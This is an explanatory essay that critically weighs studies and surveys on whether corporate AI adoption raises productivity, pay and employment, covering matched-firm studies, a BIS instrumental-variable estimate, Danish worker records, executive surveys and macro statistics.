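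Adopters were also growing faster than other firms before they adopted AI. In *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, Rice and Guerrini (2026) address this by matching 1,296 adopters with companies in the same sector that had similar size, profit margins and past growth. They counted a listed company as an adopter once its earnings calls had described actual use of AI in two consecutive quarters.

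After ChatGPT's release, adopters' revenue per employee grew 1.6 percentage points a year faster than that of matched firms (95% interval: −0.1 to 3.3). Their employment grew 0.7 points more slowly (0.1 to 1.3). Before the release, adopters' revenue per employee had grown 1.4 points more slowly than that of the matched firms.

Matching companies on past results cannot account for their plans. Rice and Guerrini warn that companies may start to talk about AI just as they begin a restructuring. Cutting staff usually raises revenue per employee for a while, so if a company presents its layoffs as an AI strategy, its revenue per employee would likely rise after it starts talking about AI, even if AI contributed nothing.

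### Why a worker's gain may not reach the accounts

*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds no meaningful productivity gain among the large US companies that adopted AI. It suggests this may be because faster work in one department piles up at a bottleneck in another, or because firms are slow to adjust their staffing. Suppose 100 accountants finish their work in 10% less time, but the firm keeps them all and wins no new clients. Its revenue and total wages stay the same, and it now also pays for the software.

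The same paper shows how an analyst's choices can affect results. Some of its estimates of market value leave out two companies whose valuations fell after they adopted AI, because the paper attributes the falls to other causes. Some companies' valuations probably also rose for reasons unrelated to AI, so leaving out only companies whose valuations fell makes AI's effect look better.

AI can lower a firm's productivity before raising it because of adjustment costs, such as training staff, cleaning up data and redesigning work. Using US Census data for 2017 and 2021, McElheran found that productivity at manufacturers first fell after they introduced industrial AI. Unfinished goods piled up and the firms shed workers. Early adopters that survived this period later grew faster than other firms, but that result leaves out the firms that did worst.

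Economists call this pattern a productivity J-curve. It is a reasonable explanation for weak early results, but it can be made to fit any result. A firm that gains nothing may be at the bottom of the curve or may have bought something useless, and its accounts look the same in both cases. The explanation is testable only if researchers specify in advance when the gains should appear. The manufacturing data also predate generative AI, and a chatbot subscription takes much less time to set up than a factory system.

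Competition can pass the gains from AI on to customers. If AI lets translators produce 25% more words a day and the price per word falls by 20%, revenue per translator stays the same (1.25 × 0.8 = 1). The firms' accounts show no gain, although their customers get more for their money. National statistics would record the gain if statisticians measured the fall in prices correctly.

### The European study and its instrument

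A working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026), uses an instrumental variable to try to remove selection bias. It covers more than 12,000 firms in the EU and the US and estimates that adopting AI raises a European firm's output per worker by 4%. The gains are largest in medium-sized and large firms. The paper finds no job losses.

The researchers matched each European firm with similar US firms. Their instrument was the share of those US firms that had adopted AI. Two Spanish furniture makers of the same kind get the same instrument value, even if one is better managed. The estimate depends only on differences between kinds of firm, so differences in management between these two cannot bias it.

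The key assumption is that US adoption is related to European productivity only through European firms' own use of AI. Suppose AI is common among US makers of medical devices and rare among US furniture makers. In Europe, 50% of device makers and 30% of furniture makers use it, a difference of 0.2. If the European device makers' productivity is 0.8% higher than the furniture makers', after adjusting for other recorded differences, the estimated effect of AI is 0.8% ÷ 0.2, or 4%. But if half of the 0.8% came from strong world demand for medical devices, the true effect would be 2%. Dividing by 0.2 makes the error five times as large.

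The study's explanation of the gain gives some reason to doubt the assumption. It attributes the 4% to capital deepening, or more equipment and software per worker. In a standard model, 1% more capital per worker raises output per worker by about 0.3%, so a 4% gain would require about 13% more capital. AI subscriptions are very unlikely to account for that much. In Baslandze and colleagues' survey, capital deepening made up only about 15% of the gain that executives credited to AI.

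Firms may have adopted AI as part of a large investment programme. The 4% would then be the effect of the whole programme, and firms would have to weigh its cost against the gain. Alternatively, AI may have spread fastest in the US among the kinds of firms that were investing heavily on both continents regardless of AI, in which case the instrument would be invalid. Researchers can check for this by testing whether US adoption rates also correlate with how productive the European firms were before they had AI. If they do, the 4% is too high.

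The average may also hide differences between uses of AI. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), which reviews data on firms' use of AI, notes that the European study treats all uses together. It also cites French data for 2018–2020 in which the effects were positive for AI used in computer security and slightly negative for AI used in administration.

### Pay and hours in Denmark

Denmark has some of the best data for following workers over time. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations highly exposed to chatbots, such as software development and customer support. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024.

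The researchers found no effect of chatbot use on pay or hours, and could rule out average effects larger than 2% in either direction. Pay did not detectably change even among people who used chatbots daily or reported saving more than an hour a day. Chatbot users earned about 9% more than comparable non-users if their employer encouraged chatbot use, and 4% more if it did not, but these gaps existed before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the researchers used difference-in-differences to remove them.

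Users' pay had been rising slightly faster than non-users' before ChatGPT, so the main estimate subtracts that earlier trend. This reduces selection bias, but it can also remove part of a real effect that builds up gradually. Without the adjustment, the monthly estimates rule out only effects above 3%. The same data show that users became more likely to move into a new occupation, so the method can detect changes of a few percent.

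The study measures pay and hours rather than output, because the researchers had firms' financial data only up to 2022. A real gain in output might therefore not appear in its results. The 2025 version, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), reported average time savings of 3%. At the top of the range mentioned earlier, 7% of that gain would pass into pay, raising it by about 0.2%, a tenth of the smallest effect the current version can rule out.

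Difference-in-differences would also miss any effect that users and non-users shared, for example if chatbots lowered pay throughout an occupation. Humlum and Vestergaard consider this unlikely, because the 11 occupations kept a stable 20% share of all hours and earnings in Denmark. Their results provide little evidence about the AI agents that spread after 2024.

### What executives report

Executives can report on AI's effects long before the accounts of thousands of firms are available. Both large surveys from around the end of 2025 found small effects so far, though executives expected larger ones.

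| Survey | Measure of productivity | Effect so far | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yotzov and colleagues, four countries | Sales per employee | +0.29% over three years | +1.4% over the next three years |
| Baslandze and colleagues, US | Perceived output per worker | +1.8% in 2025 | +3.0% in 2026 |
| Baslandze and colleagues, US | Change in revenue minus change in jobs | +0.6% in 2025 | +1.8% in 2026 |

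In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, 69% of firms used AI, but 89% of executives reported no effect on productivity. The average reported gain of 0.29% is rough because executives chose from broad ranges. The researchers counted any gain below 5% as 2.5%, which makes the average too high if most of those gains were nearer 1%. But an executive whose firm gained 0.3% would probably have chosen "no impact", which would make the average too low.

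Baslandze and colleagues asked nearly 750 executives how much AI had changed output per worker, and separately how much it had changed revenue and employment. The direct answers averaged three times the gain implied by the revenue and employment answers. Both figures come from the executives' judgments about what AI had caused, not from company accounts, although the researchers describe the difference as a gap between perceived and measured productivity.

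The researchers think the gap probably reflects delays before better work brings in more revenue. They note that the perceived gain for 2025 is about the same as the implied gain for 2026. But the 2026 figure is a forecast that the executives made when they estimated the 2025 gain, so the match is not good evidence of a one-year delay. The executives may instead have overestimated AI's effect on output, or their firms may have passed some of the gain on to customers.

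Both teams show that their respondents forecast sales well. This suggests the samples are good, but it does not show that executives know what sales would have been without AI. The developers in METR's first trial also forecast their task times fairly well but misjudged AI's effect.

### AI investment and productivity growth

*Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026) measures a firm's investment in AI by how many people with AI skills it employs. Among US public firms, an increase of one standard deviation in this measure was associated with about one percentage point more productivity growth a year from 2018 to 2024 (summarized in Babina, *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*). Over six years, that adds up to about 6%.

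The researchers found no such association in the previous decade. This is evidence against one kind of selection, because if well-run firms had always hired more AI specialists and grown faster, the association should have appeared earlier too. But after 2018, the pandemic increased demand for online services, and many of the firms that provide them employ a lot of AI specialists. Firms that sell AI would also have both more AI staff and fast growth, regardless of how much their customers gained.

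Babina and colleagues trace the gains to jobs that build lasting knowledge within the firm, such as creating systems that record how it does things. This fits the idea that the benefits of AI take time to appear, but the estimate is still only an association. It also concerns AI specialists, so it doesn't apply to a firm that only buys chatbot subscriptions.

### From tasks to the whole economy

Economists often estimate AI's effect on an economy with a simple formula:

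gain in productivity = share of the economy's work affected × average cost saving on that work

The formula follows from Hulten's theorem, under which a small cost saving in an activity raises total productivity in proportion to that activity's share of the economy. Suppose AI could help with 20% of all work by value, and within ten years firms use it for a quarter of that work and cut the cost of that quarter by 15%. The productivity gain is 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.15, or 0.75% over the decade. If firms use AI for all of the work it could help with and save 30%, the gain is 6%.

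Published estimates vary even more. Yotzov and colleagues cite Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise US total factor productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, and Briggs and Kodnani's estimate that it will raise labour productivity growth by 1.5 percentage points a year, which compounds to about 16% over ten years. According to Baslandze and colleagues, Aghion and Bunel use a framework similar to Acemoglu's and get estimates from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year. The highest is about 18 times the lowest, so the result depends almost entirely on the inputs.

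Any bias in task-level evidence carries over to the estimates for firms and the economy that are built on it. If people use AI for the tasks it does best and save 30% of their time on them, but would save only 10% on the rest, applying 30% to all the work could make the estimate up to three times too high. The percentage saved in cost is also smaller than the percentage saved in time, because wages are only part of a task's cost. If wages make up 60% of the cost, a 30% time saving cuts the cost by 18%, before paying for the AI.

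Estimates from randomized trials can also be too high when applied to whole firms or the economy. Imas points out that trials prompt people to use AI and often train them, whereas only 36% of workers in a survey by the consulting firm BCG felt properly trained.

The formula can also produce too low an estimate, because it counts only cost savings on existing work. In Baslandze and colleagues' survey, productivity gains were most closely linked to better products and reaching more customers. A drug or service that would not exist without AI has no earlier cost to reduce, so the formula leaves it out.

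### What the productivity statistics can show

US business productivity grew by an average of 2.6% a year in 2024 and 2025, compared with 1% in the ten years before the pandemic, according to TD Economics. The earlier average is not a reliable counterfactual for estimating AI's effect, because productivity growth has risen and fallen many times without AI. Some of the extra 1.6 percentage points a year may have come from workers settling into better jobs after the pandemic, or from new businesses, which have been forming unusually fast since 2021.

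The timing also weakens the case that AI caused the growth. Yotzov and colleagues cite Census data showing that only 5% of US businesses, employing 9% of workers, used AI in February 2024. For these firms alone to add 1.6 points to national productivity growth, their productivity growth would have had to be about 18 points higher in a single year. The Census figures may miss workers who use chatbots on their own initiative, but that use would have to be extremely productive to make up the difference.

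The executive surveys suggest that AI contributed to the extra growth, but how much depends on which of the executives' judgments is right. If the average of 0.29% over three years applied to the US, AI would account for about a sixteenth of the extra growth. The implied gain of 0.6% for 2025 would account for over a third of that year's extra growth, and the perceived gain of 1.8% would account for more than all of it.

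Comparing productivity growth across sectors is more informative than looking at the national figure, because every sector went through the same pandemic and interest rate changes. Syverson (2026) found that productivity growth had picked up more in sectors where more firms used AI. But there are few sectors, and the association was too weak to rule out chance. Even a strong association would not by itself show that AI caused the difference, because sectors such as software and restaurants differ in many ways besides their use of AI.

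### The missing white-collar jobs

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimated that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if its pre-pandemic trend had continued. They attributed the gap to people never being hired and named AI as a possible cause, as Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs*.

The 1.5 million figure is the gap between actual employment and a trend line, so it depends on the growth rate assumed for the trend. For a group of 60 million jobs, lowering the assumed annual growth rate by 0.4 percentage points would eliminate the gap in a little over six years. Firms also hired heavily during the pandemic, and higher interest rates later made expansion more expensive. White-collar employment has been falling since April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, when very few firms had adopted AI. The rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs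 since then, so the decline is specific to white-collar work, but this doesn't show that AI caused it.

A better test is whether jobs disappeared mainly at firms that use AI. Humlum and Vestergaard ran this test in Denmark, where the share of jobs held by early-career workers in the exposed occupations fell by about 0.6 percentage points. The share changed no differently at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at other workplaces. Adoption at the workplaces that encouraged it could explain at most 0.14 points of the fall, or less than a quarter. The test would miss job losses at firms that stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work later, and the Danish data end two years before the US estimate.

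Some US evidence points more clearly to an effect of AI. Yotzov and colleagues cite a study of payroll records in which employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to less exposed ones. The comparison adjusts for shocks that hit a whole firm, so it is much stronger evidence than an employment trend alone. But the study classifies occupations by whether AI could do the work, not by whether employers used it.

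Executives' estimates are too small to explain the whole gap. US executives told Yotzov and colleagues that AI had cut employment by 0.09% over three years, and those surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues expected a further fall of less than 0.4% in 2026. In a private workforce of about 135 million, these cuts would total fewer than 700,000 jobs of all kinds. The true number could be higher, because executives may not notice every job they would otherwise have created. AI has probably contributed to the gap, but the 1.5 million is not an estimate of its effect.

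### Whether spending proves value

Firms sometimes keep paying for things that aren't worth the cost, as eBay did with its unprofitable search ads. Continued spending on AI therefore does not prove that AI is worth what it costs, though some people argue that it does.

Firms that buy AI have some advantages over eBay in judging whether their spending is worthwhile. Employees use the tools themselves and can complain if they don't work, whereas nobody at eBay could see what a customer would have done without an ad. Most firms also rent AI, so they can easily stop paying for it. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues' *AI, productivity, and work* reports that subscriptions, services and training make up 65% of AI spending at smaller firms and 54% at large ones. Renewing a subscription is better evidence of value than continuing to use a machine the firm has already paid for, although eBay could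 also have stopped its ads at any time.

A typical firm spends too little on AI for its spending to reveal much about productivity gains. The median firm in Baslandze and colleagues' survey had 118 employees and expected to spend $35,000 on AI in 2026, or roughly $300 per employee. If an employee costs $80,000 a year, AI pays for itself by saving about eight hours of useful work a year. The spending suggests that managers expect at least that much, but it is no evidence of a 20% gain. A firm with the survey's median revenue of $46 million also couldn't tell from its accounts whether the $35,000 had paid off.

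Spending on AI can also make sense for each firm but add little to the economy, as when two insurers buy AI sales tools to win each other's customers.

The largest sums go into data centres, based on what technology companies expect to sell. GDP counts a data centre as investment when the company builds it, whether or not anyone later finds a profitable use for it. The building boom can therefore raise measured growth before AI has made any of its users more productive.
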